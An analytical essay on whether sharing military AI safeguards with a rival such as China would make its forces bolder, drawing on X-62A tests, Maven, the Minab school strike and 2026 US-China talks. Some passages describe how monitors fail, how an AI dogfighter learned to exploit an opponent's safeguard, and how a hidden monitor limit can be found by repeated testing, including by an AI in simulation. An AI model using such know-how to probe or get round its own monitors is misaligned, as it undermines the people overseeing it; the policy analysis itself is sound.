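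This is different from a pilot flying lower because of Auto GCAS. The flights had a high altitude floor and built up cautiously from defensive to head-on manoeuvres, so the safeguards did not lead to reckless flying. They did speed up the development of a weapon. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024) that until an AI actually flies, "it's all guesswork". Fortune also reported that there was no indication at the time that China could test such agents outside a simulator. A safety system for test aircraft could therefore have helped China build better AI pilots, even if its commanders had kept every operating limit unchanged.

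### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the early X-62A flights left out real sensors, enemy interference, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since started to fill some of these gaps. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16, with a human supervising.

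The Air Force now wants to use similar software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. It aims to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In October, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new jets from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The next month, several of them flew in formation and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December, one had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

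These aircraft have no safety pilot to disconnect the AI and no crew to lose, so commanders may accept more crashes and have less need of a monitor to protect the aircraft itself. A monitor matters more for protecting people nearby. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of its leader. A wingman 60 metres away may already be outside the safe region if it is closing too fast to turn aside. If a pilot can rely on a monitor to maintain the 30-metre separation, the uncrewed jet can fly in closer formation or turn harder beside the crewed one.

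Any flight-test programme starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones as engineers correct faults, so the widening range of tasks in 2026 is not evidence that safeguards caused the change. The evidence would be stronger if the Air Force had approved a particular formation or manoeuvre only after installing a monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor works best when engineers can define a danger by height, speed or distance. For example, it can stop a weapon from leaving a permitted area. But nobody can write a similarly simple check for whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher or a bus, so engineers need other safeguards for such judgements.

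One safeguard is software that compares what the AI's sensors receive with its training data and flags inputs that differ too much. The aircraft can then hand the decision to a human or leave the area. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) shows why this is needed. It trained an AI to fight another uncrewed aircraft in simulation, then tested it against eight opponent strategies from 400 random starting positions. The AI generally did well, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions.

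A commander who has a detector that flags unfamiliar scenes can relax the rule that confines an AI to the places, weather and opponents on which engineers have tested it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI misidentifies 1% of vehicles in the desert where it was trained and 20% in unfamiliar terrain. In the desert, it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 identifications. The force then adds a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and never raises a false alarm, so the commander also sends the AI into unfamiliar terrain, where it encounters another 1,000 vehicles. It refers 900 to a human and identifies the other 100 itself, making 20 more mistakes and bringing its total to 30.

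The AI's own mistakes have tripled, from 10 to 30, even though the detector works as advertised. Without the detector, the same wider use would have produced 210 mistakes. The true number might be higher than 30, because the scenes the detector misses are the ones that look familiar, as good decoys are designed to.

Designers can catch more unfamiliar scenes if they accept more false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare because they interrupt the mission, with lift doors, which should hardly ever fail to detect a person in the way. A force that wants its AI to keep working will be tempted to keep false alarms rare in targeting too, though failing to flag an unfamiliar scene there may lead the AI to kill civilians or hit a rival's forces by mistake.

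### Well-calibrated confidence

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. When it identifies vehicles with 90% confidence, for example, it should be correct about 90% of the time. Calibration helps a commander know when to rely on the AI, although it does not make the AI more accurate.

Suppose an AI correctly identifies 90% of 1,000 vehicles, and the commander requires at least 95% accuracy before acting without a human check. Without a useful confidence score, a human must check every identification. Now suppose a calibrated score divides the vehicles into 500 that the AI identifies with 99% accuracy and 500 that it identifies with 81% accuracy. The AI's overall accuracy is still 90%, but the commander can now act on the first 500 identifications without a human check, and about five of those will be wrong.

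Calibration can fail when conditions change, because engineers measure it on a particular set of cases. If the enemy repaints its vehicles or starts using decoys, the AI may still report 99% confidence when it is right only 80% of the time. The 500 unchecked decisions would then include about 100 mistakes. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could warn of this, so the two safeguards work better together. But having both also gives a commander more reason to remove the human check.

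### Hazards that nobody wrote into the monitor

A monitor covers only the hazards engineers have written into it. This is the most serious weakness of runtime assurance when people respond to it by using a system more boldly. A blunt rule, such as flying slowly, gives some protection against dangers nobody has thought of, and replacing it with an exact rule removes that protection.

Suppose the drone encounters a thin wire that its sensors can detect only from 15 metres away. Under the old limit of 10 m/s, it stops in 12 metres, before reaching the wire, although nobody wrote the rule with wires in mind. With the monitor, the drone is flying at 21 m/s towards a wall 50 metres away when it detects the wire, and it hits the wire at almost 19 m/s, even though the monitor correctly calculated the distance needed to stop before the wall. Engineers could add a speed limit based on what the sensors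 can detect, but only after recognising the problem.

In the 2024 X-62A flights, Singletary and colleagues limited the aircraft's height, position and g, but left changes in airspeed out of the model because their system did not control speed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they suggest that limits on pitch and angle of attack might prevent this. A pilot has time to recover at 18,700 feet, but near the ground an aircraft that obeys every programmed limit could still become too slow to climb away. Their claim that add-on modules like theirs let people deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks" is therefore too strong.

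Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone fleet has 12 crashes a year, ten into obstacles and two from other causes. If operators flew the drones as before, a monitor would cut obstacle crashes to one, leaving three in all. But suppose operators double the drones' speed, and crashes from other causes rise to eight. The total is then nine, so bolder use has offset two-thirds of the safety gain. If crashes from other causes rose to 12, the fleet would have 13 crashes, more than it started with, even though the monitor still prevented nine in ten obstacle crashes.

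Monitors can also conflict with one another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in doing so. When that boundary is the border of a hostile state, the safeguard prevents a crash that would have affected only one side but causes an incursion that could involve both. A single system that considers both dangers can choose a better escape, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

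In war, the enemy can also exploit a predictable safeguard. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested an AI against simulated opponents that sometimes had a safeguard to keep them from flying too low, and found that this setting affected the results more than any other. The AI had learned to defeat opponents by exploiting the safeguard. A force that discovers such a weakness may loosen or switch off its monitors in combat, when it already depends on aircraft it considered safe enough to use only because they had monitors.

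## Would AI safeguards raise a rival's tempo of operations?

A force can raise its tempo without flying any aircraft closer to its limits. If a headquarters approves targets twice as fast and has enough aircraft and bombs, its aircraft can hit twice as many targets while flying at the same height and speed. The law of stretched systems predicts that commanders will use any spare capacity to raise the tempo. But a safeguard creates spare capacity only if caution was limiting the force, and forces often run short of aircraft, missiles or targets first.

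### Where caution slows a force

Human review is the most obvious delay, because someone has to look at each target before a strike. An AI that finds more targets lengthens the queue. Reviewers could use a well-calibrated confidence score to shorten it by identifying which cases need only a quick look.

Troops also hold back for fear of hitting their own side. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2003), a short commentary, says that infantry had for sixty years been wary of calling in bombers because it was hard to identify a target accurately for the pilot. Once soldiers could measure a target's position with a laser and pass it to a satellite-guided bomb, aircraft dropped many more bombs close to friendly troops. The commentary gives no figures, but if the new bombs were a tenth as likely to hit friendly troops and soldiers called for five times as many, friendly-fire casualties would fall by 50%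 instead of 90%. The extra strikes would offset 44% of the safety gain, and the enemy would face five times as many close strikes. An AI that reliably recognised friendly vehicles might have a similar effect.

Mistakes can slow a force for days. Suppose a force makes one serious mistake per ten days of operations and stops for two days after each. It is then active for 10 days out of 12. A safeguard that halves the rate of mistakes makes it active for 20 days out of 22, which raises its tempo by 9%. The force gains this time only if it would otherwise stop after its mistakes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that no rule makes the US military pause after grave civilian harm.

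One person can also supervise only a limited number of machines. If each drone needs a minute of attention after every four minutes alone, an operator can manage five. A monitor that lets the drones work safely alone for nine minutes raises the number to ten. But these figures hold only if the drones need help one at a time. If bad weather makes all ten need help at once, the last one waits nine minutes, so a careful commander would assign fewer.

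### When review is the bottleneck

Suppose 20 reviewers spend ten minutes on each case, so that together they clear 120 an hour. The force then adopts a confidence score that its commanders trust, and 70% of cases get only a two-minute check. The average case now takes

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 minutes

and the same 20 people clear about 270 an hour. If the force has only enough aircraft and missiles to act on 150, its tempo rises by 25% and the gain stops there.

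At 150 cases an hour, 11 reviewers could do the work. The commander could move the other nine to finding new targets, or keep all 20 and let them spend an average of eight minutes on each case, almost as long as before. A force that is short of missiles can therefore use much of the benefit to review cases more carefully, although it doesn't have to.

The same limit can determine whether mistakes become more common. Suppose the score also halves the share of approved targets that are wrong, because reviewers concentrate on the doubtful ones. The number of wrong approvals would still rise by about an eighth at 270 cases an hour, but it would fall by more than a third at 150.

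### Friendly-force tracking in Iraq

Some American and British vehicles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq carried Blue Force Tracker, a screen that showed where other equipped units were. Each device sent its position by satellite every five minutes or 800 metres, whereas units had routinely reported theirs every hour or two. The tracker could help prevent friendly fire and also carried text messages.

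The American advance on Baghdad was unusually fast, and the Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) concludes that the tempo "would not have been possible" without the tracker. The study is based on 29 structured interviews, in which researchers asked how much of the improvement from all the new equipment came from the tracker. The eight American answers averaged 58%, and the 21 British answers averaged 12%.

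Distance probably explains much of the gap. An American cavalry commander said his unit operated 40 to 200 kilometres ahead of its division instead of the usual 10 to 20. That put American units beyond the range of their ordinary radios, and the tracker let them receive orders on the move. British operations covered only about 70 kilometres, a distance over which radios worked well, and British troops used the tracker mainly to confirm what they already knew. But the Americans also had about three times as many devices in comparable units and more time to train.

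The tracker therefore sped up the Americans largely by solving a communications problem. The experience of one British company is a closer example of a safeguard loosening caution. The company had to take about 20 armoured vehicles across a crowded supply route without running into other units. Its commander used the tracker's screen to find a gap in the traffic, and the company took its objective 12 hours before the rest of its battlegroup took theirs.

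Troops sometimes waited because of what the tracker showed. An American brigade was due to seize a bridge over the Euphrates, with a second brigade planned to be four hours behind it. The screen showed the second brigade was up to 18 hours behind, so the first delayed its assault. Defense Update's *Tactical Operations Center Performance* reports that a tank commander near Karbala was about to let the company fire at anything moving ahead, but ordered "Hold!" when an icon for a friendly unit appeared on the screen.

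The Office of Force Transformation was promoting networked warfare, so it had a reason to welcome the study's conclusion. The researchers also had no similar brigade without the tracker for comparison. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* records that the main American division received other new equipment at the same time, including better scouting sensors and more satellite bandwidth. Weak Iraqi resistance also made a fast advance easier. Still, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that friendly-fire casualties had gone down. If the tracker contributed to both the faster advance and the drop in casualties, the added speed did not cancel out the whole safety gain.

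### Maven and the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone and radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The United States relied on it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. An official statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the time as "seconds".

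The strike counts do not show how much of this speed came from Maven, since the two countries also had many aircraft and missiles and had prepared targets in advance. They show even less about safeguards, because Maven raises tempo mainly by saving people work, which would speed up a force whether or not the system was safe.

The United States seems to have relied on Maven before it was as accurate as a person. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved considerably by 2026. But if a rival is equally willing to rely on unproven AI, a safeguard will do little to speed up its operations. The Ukrainian drone makers in the same article were more cautious because they considered the risk of collateral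 damage from automatic targeting too high. Software that reliably recognised civilians might remove that reason for caution.

The war also shows that the limit on tempo can shift from the speed of target review to the supply of targets. After the first day, the two forces hit roughly 400 targets a day on average for the rest of the month, less than half the opening rate. By July, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Faster review then helps little unless commanders accept targets they would have rejected earlier.

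The United States introduced Maven's image analysis in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before and after, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the extra strikes alone would have raised the toll to about 60. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain the higher tempo even without AI. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

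### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, but American records still listed the site as military.

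AI's role is disputed. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry found officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts may be right, because software that draws on an old record can recommend the wrong building, and an officer who sees the same record has little reason to object. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

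The targeting database automatically warned that some of the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking, and a senior officer had to approve each target. Commanders approved the strikes anyway. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports that, according to CNN's sources, they did so for "expediency".

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) gives a fuller account of the same reporting. Analysts were trying to update thousands of records before the war. They began with moving targets and immediate threats, and never reached the fixed site beside the school. One analyst noticed the changes there but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official database.

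A faster final review would probably not have helped. If each target took ten minutes, about seven reviewers working at any one time could check 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Comparing years of satellite images for thousands of sites takes far longer, and analysts had not finished that work.

### Checks that slow a force down

The warnings at Minab belong to a large class of safeguards that slow operations. An AI may refuse a request, abort an attack or require a human to look again. The recipient's tempo falls if it obeys such a safeguard, but a recipient in a hurry may ignore the safeguard and lose its protection.

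The United States had removed other checks before the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had earlier improved their targeting by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on nearby civilians. Harici reports that the command responsible for Iran then went from ten civilian-harm specialists to one. According to ProPublica, the Trump administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of targets. This is nearly the opposite of risk compensation, because the force became more aggressive while giving up safeguards.

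Checks after a strike are easy to drop too. By early July, the military had not ordered the standard third stage of its damage assessment at Minab, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest danger is that nobody checks the result afterwards. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians.

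That may be changing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when it sells its software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that the military and the company have made to Maven since the strike. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Humans still approve the strikes, and Maven cannot correct the official databases by itself.

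Automating a slow check makes people less likely to skip it. Suppose 50 analysts have to check 1,000 old records at half an hour each, which takes them ten hours. If software reliably clears 80% of the records, the analysts can finish the rest in two hours. A commander under pressure is more likely to wait two hours than ten.

Whether this software raises a rival's tempo depends on whether the rival would have completed its checks without it. The software saves eight hours for a force that always completes them. If the force would have skipped them, the software slows it by two hours but makes it less likely to bomb a school.

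### Do armed forces adopt AI sooner when they trust it?

A safeguard could also raise tempo by bringing AI into service sooner. The Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) made this argument, saying that troops and their leaders would not use AI effectively unless they trusted it. The official who credited the X-62A's safety system with speeding up tests of AI pilots made a similar point from experience.

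The Pentagon had a reason to present safety as an advantage, and its later conduct does not fit the argument well. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. An institution that holds this view will adopt AI with or without better safeguards, though individual officers may still refuse to rely on a system that keeps failing.

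Chinese public statements emphasize control more. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for military AI to remain under human control. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* argued in 2025 that AI should help commanders rather than replace them. These statements show what China wants others to believe about its policy but do not show how its units use AI.

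Chinese specialists have been franker about the technology's weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which they worried about scarce data, inadequate testing and whether AI systems were trustworthy. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat experience to test these systems against. If commanders share these doubts, better testing could bring Chinese AI into service sooner, and might make more difference in China than in the United States.

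The Chinese Communist Party also wants to be sure that its armed forces obey, and this may worry China's leaders more than accuracy does. Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that a military reluctant to delegate decisions to junior officers might find automation attractive. In that case, a safeguard that guarantees control from the top, such as a reliable way to recall or disable a weapon, could speed up deployment more than one that reduces errors. Coded locks may have similarly sped up the deployment of nuclear weapons.

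### Which safeguards are likely to raise tempo

The effect depends mostly on whether a safeguard replaces a slow human task or adds a new one.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on tempo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted confidence scores | Up, if human review is the bottleneck | Arithmetic only, with no field comparison |
| Tracking or recognition of friendly forces | Up, with occasional pauses | Interviews and incidents from Iraq in 2003 |
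| Monitors that let machines work alone for longer | Up, if supervisors are scarce | Arithmetic, and faster testing of the X-62A |
| Automated checks of old intelligence | Up in a careful force, slightly down in one that skips checks | Inference from Minab |
| Warnings, refusals and required approvals | Down if obeyed, otherwise no change | Warnings that commanders bypassed before Minab |

The evidence for the last row is the most direct, though it comes from anonymous sources and a single war. It also shows a problem with trying to make a rival safer without making it faster. Safeguards that add delay are the least likely to speed up the rival's forces, but commanders have the strongest reason to switch them off at the start of a war, when old intelligence and hurried decisions are most dangerous.

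## Which AI safeguards could be given to a rival without strengthening its forces?

Almost any working safeguard strengthens the force that receives it, if only by preventing the loss of some aircraft and crews. A state considering sharing one therefore has to weigh the accidents the safeguard would prevent against the strength it would add to the rival.

### A rule for sharing

The state should share the safeguard if

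fall in the risk of a shared accident × harm from that accident > cost of facing a more effective rival

The harm and the cost both mean those to the donor, over the same period. The fall in risk is what remains after the recipient has started to use its systems more boldly. Preventing accidents that harm only the rival, such as its fighter hitting a hill, adds only to the donor's cost.

Suppose a shared accident would do the donor 100 units of harm and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A safeguard would cut that chance to 1% if the recipient changed nothing. If the recipient becomes slightly bolder, the chance falls only to 1.2%, and the recipient's added effectiveness does the donor 0.5 units of harm. The donor still avoids 0.8 units of expected harm from accidents, so sharing leaves it better off. If the recipient becomes much bolder, the chance falls only to 1.8%, and the added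 effectiveness does 1.5 units of harm. Sharing then avoids only 0.2 units of expected harm from accidents, so the donor should keep the safeguard to itself.

Bolder use offsets 20% of the safety gain in the case where sharing benefits the donor and 80% in the case where it doesn't. If the harm to the donor rises linearly between these cases, sharing stops being beneficial once the offset passes about 31%. Bolder use hurts the donor by both reducing the safety gain and making the rival more effective, so a fairly modest offset can make sharing a net harm.

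The answer also depends heavily on how bad the accident would be. Even with the 80% offset, sharing would be worthwhile if the accident did more than 750 units of harm instead of 100. A state that fears an accidental nuclear war might reasonably share a safeguard that it expects its rival to exploit. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, so the rule is most useful for identifying safeguards that clearly should or should not be shared.

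### Six safeguards compared

The easiest safeguards to share are those that mainly prevent accidents harmful to both sides and that crews can't rely on in combat. The judgments below are inferences from how each safeguard works, since nobody has tested these safeguards on a rival.

| Safeguard | Accidents it mainly prevents | Can operators lean on it in combat? | Share with a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
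| Limits that stop escalation | Shared | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Shared | Hardly | Yes |
| Locks on who may authorise use | Shared | No, but leaders may spread weapons more widely | Usually |
| Shared test procedures | Either, depending on the test | Not directly, but good results may bring a weapon into service | Only tests for shared dangers |
| Runtime monitors | Private, unless they enforce a border | Yes | Seldom |
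| Friend-or-foe recognition | Private, though it also protects neutrals | Yes | Seldom |

A limit that stops escalation might prevent an AI from attacking early-warning radars, or require a human to decide on any action likely to widen a war. Such limits give the recipient's commanders no extra speed or accuracy. They also address a danger that better-functioning AI could make worse. CNAS (2021) warned that even military AI that works properly could push the pace of combat beyond human control, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". However, a recipient can remove a limit without anyone outside noticing.

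Incident reporting lets one state tell another that a drone crossed the border because of a fault, not on orders. A report comes after the accident, so crews cannot rely on it to prevent one. National leaders might still take more risks if they trusted reporting to calm a crisis, as some analysts fear they do with hotlines. A report also reveals what the sender was operating, so states will probably report less than they know.

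A lock could keep an AI-guided missile from attacking until a national commander entered a code. This would help prevent unauthorised attacks without making the missile more likely to hit. But a government that is sure of its control may deploy more weapons or keep them readier to fire, as the United States worried Pakistan would. Locks are therefore safer to share once the rival has deployed the weapons.

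Whether sharing a test procedure would strengthen a rival's forces depends mostly on what it tests. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen addresses a disaster that could cross borders, and passing it makes no weapon more accurate. But the rival's commanders can use a test of whether a targeting system still recognises tanks in fog to learn when they can rely on that system. Chinese specialists have complained that their military AI lacks adequate testing, so a good test of this kind could remove one of the things holding it back.

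Runtime monitors mostly protect the recipient's own aircraft and let them fly closer to their limits. A monitor that only keeps drones out of a neighbour's airspace prevents incursions that could start a fight, and it doesn't help the drones fly lower or faster. But keeping an aircraft away from a border involves similar mathematics to keeping it away from the ground, so engineers who received a border monitor could probably build a ground-avoidance monitor too.

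Friend-or-foe recognition is probably the worst of the six to give away. It mainly keeps a force from hitting its own side, and troops who trust it can call for strikes closer to themselves. It might also stop a nervous air defence crew from shooting down an airliner, an accident that could harm both sides. A donor could supply only the part that recognises civilian aircraft, but a crew that can quickly rule those out can also fire sooner at everything else.

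### What researchers recommend

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four ways a state could lose by cooperating: the work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four areas of research against these risks, and judge verification and shared protocols to be less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

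Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This seldom makes the system more capable, though inspectors in a data centre might learn other things. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is riskier because the recipient could also use it to build harmful systems.

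Evaluations can reveal ways to make a model perform better. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability look for instructions that bring it out. One such instruction, "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a numerical test of that skill as a target.

The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues covers only one side of the sharing rule, because they did not set out to compare benefits. It deals mainly with secrets and capabilities, and they mention bolder use only briefly, when they note that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment. The limited attention to bolder use matters for monitors. They consider it less risky for rivals to cooperate on evaluating the systems that supervise AI than on evaluating the models themselves. That seems right for software that watches a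 language model for dangerous answers, but it would be a poor guide to a monitor that lets a combat drone fly twice as fast.

RAND takes the risk of bolder use more seriously, warning that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More trustworthy AI is more likely to be used in military systems, where it could make China a stronger opponent. If the AI is only slightly safer and still unreliable, commanders might trust it just enough to use it, and it could then cause a crisis.

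RAND therefore prefers cooperation on risk-management protocols and incident reporting over technical help. It concedes that some of this cooperation could have the same seatbelt effect. The clearer advantage is that it reveals fewer technical secrets, and the United States might learn from it too. When the commentary appeared in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

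*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that Americans would probably want their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer, even if it also made the model 2% more capable. This is convincing for dangers such as engineered pathogens or a model escaping human control, because the shared harm could be enormous and the rival's forces would gain little.

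The argument is less convincing for weapons, because the rival can gain far more than a 2% rise in capability. Suppose an army will field a targeting system only if it fails in no more than 4% of cases, and the present version fails in 5%. Making the system 25% safer cuts its failure rate to 3.75%, so the army can now field a weapon it would otherwise have kept out of service.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours sharing tools, but only for narrowly defined risks. These include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability problems such as false statements and mistaken recommendations that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Tools for the reliability problems could also strengthen a rival's forces, since a fix for mistaken recommendations would be just as useful in a military headquarters. In an article summarised in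 ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro supports incident reporting, joint research and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

The donor may also learn about its rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see safety talks as a way to gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This belongs on the left side of the sharing rule, though China presumably expects to learn about the United States too.

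### Official talks in 2026

The United States and China have so far mostly chosen the safer options on the list. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May to begin a dialogue on AI, and officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

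In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

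This last agreement goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a "major" action, and one drone shooting at one aircraft might not count. Breaking Defense (2025) had earlier published a proposal for the two governments to work out how to implement and verify even the nuclear commitment, which would be a sensible place to start.

The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. That last point may partly reassure a donor worried about strengthening its rival,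 but measures this weak may not prevent many accidents.

Trump has been reluctant to go much further. In September he said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's stated concern was that rules would hold back American AI, not that safer AI would make Chinese forces bolder.

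### Attaching conditions

A donor could share a riskier safeguard in return for limits on how the recipient uses it. For example, it might offer a drone monitor if the recipient agrees to keep its armed drones 50 kilometres from a disputed border. If the recipient complied, the offset might be 20% instead of 80%.

The donor gains 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5) if the recipient keeps the condition and loses 1.3 (1.5 minus 0.2) if the recipient breaks it, so sharing benefits the donor on average only if the chance of compliance is above 81%. That is a lot to expect of a rival, especially in a war, when it could drop the condition and keep the monitor.

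Some conditions are easier to check than others. Radar can show where a drone flies, but nobody can tell from outside how its software chooses targets. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. AI inspectors have no tools as reliable. Bucknall and colleagues say that mathematical methods for proving how AI systems behave are severely underdeveloped, and warn that a rival that helped build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and then fake compliance.

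A donor's conditions also cover only the item it shares. Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, restricted military use of its satellites, and governments that wanted military satellites built separate ones. A state that learns how a monitor works could likewise build another version that no agreement covers.

Sheehan objects to a different kind of bargain, in which China would promise more safety work in exchange for looser controls on computer chips. He argues that safety is too complex for a government to do well as a half-hearted concession. The same may be true of limits on use, since a recipient that accepts a limit only to obtain the technology has an incentive to evade it.

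The donor could instead build the limit into the safeguard, so that the monitor works only at moderate speeds or in a particular area. This design left the imaginary commander with no reason to become bolder. But if the donor shares the source code, the recipient's engineers can remove the restriction. If it withholds the code, the recipient may suspect a hidden switch, as Pakistani officials did with American locks.

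### Acting late and hiding the limit

People have little reason to depend on a safeguard that acts at the last possible moment, which may be why few pilots seem to wait for Auto GCAS to pull the aircraft up.

An AI pilot trained only to win would have no such reluctance, so the designers would have to penalize each takeover in some other way, for example by sending the aircraft home. Suppose that bolder flying lets a drone hit 20% more targets on each completed sortie but triggers the monitor on a quarter of sorties, and the drone hits nothing on those. It then hits 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as many targets as before, so bolder flying is no longer an advantage.

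The recipient would probably remove this penalty or switch off the whole monitor, as pilots did with warning systems that interrupted their attacks. Acting late also leaves less room for errors in the map or the model of the aircraft. Delaying a safeguard to discourage bold use therefore makes it somewhat worse at preventing accidents, including the shared ones that were the donor's reason for giving it away.

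The donor could also withhold any warning display like the F-16's chevrons, so that operators have to keep a larger margin. But careful operators would then lose the chance to break off before the system intervenes, and people may distrust a system that takes control without warning.

A determined recipient could still find a hidden limit by testing. If its engineers knew only that a monitor intervened at some height within a 128-metre band, they could locate that height to within a metre in seven tests by halving the band each time. An AI could run a similar search in a simulator. Some safeguards, such as confidence scores, cannot be hidden because they work only if users see them.

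### If the rival would build it anyway

All these precautions depend on the rival needing the donor's help. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive despite having far less computing power, and that future advances in AI safety may well come from China. A rival that can build its own monitor has no reason to accept conditions or a deliberately awkward design, and refusing to share would only delay that rival.

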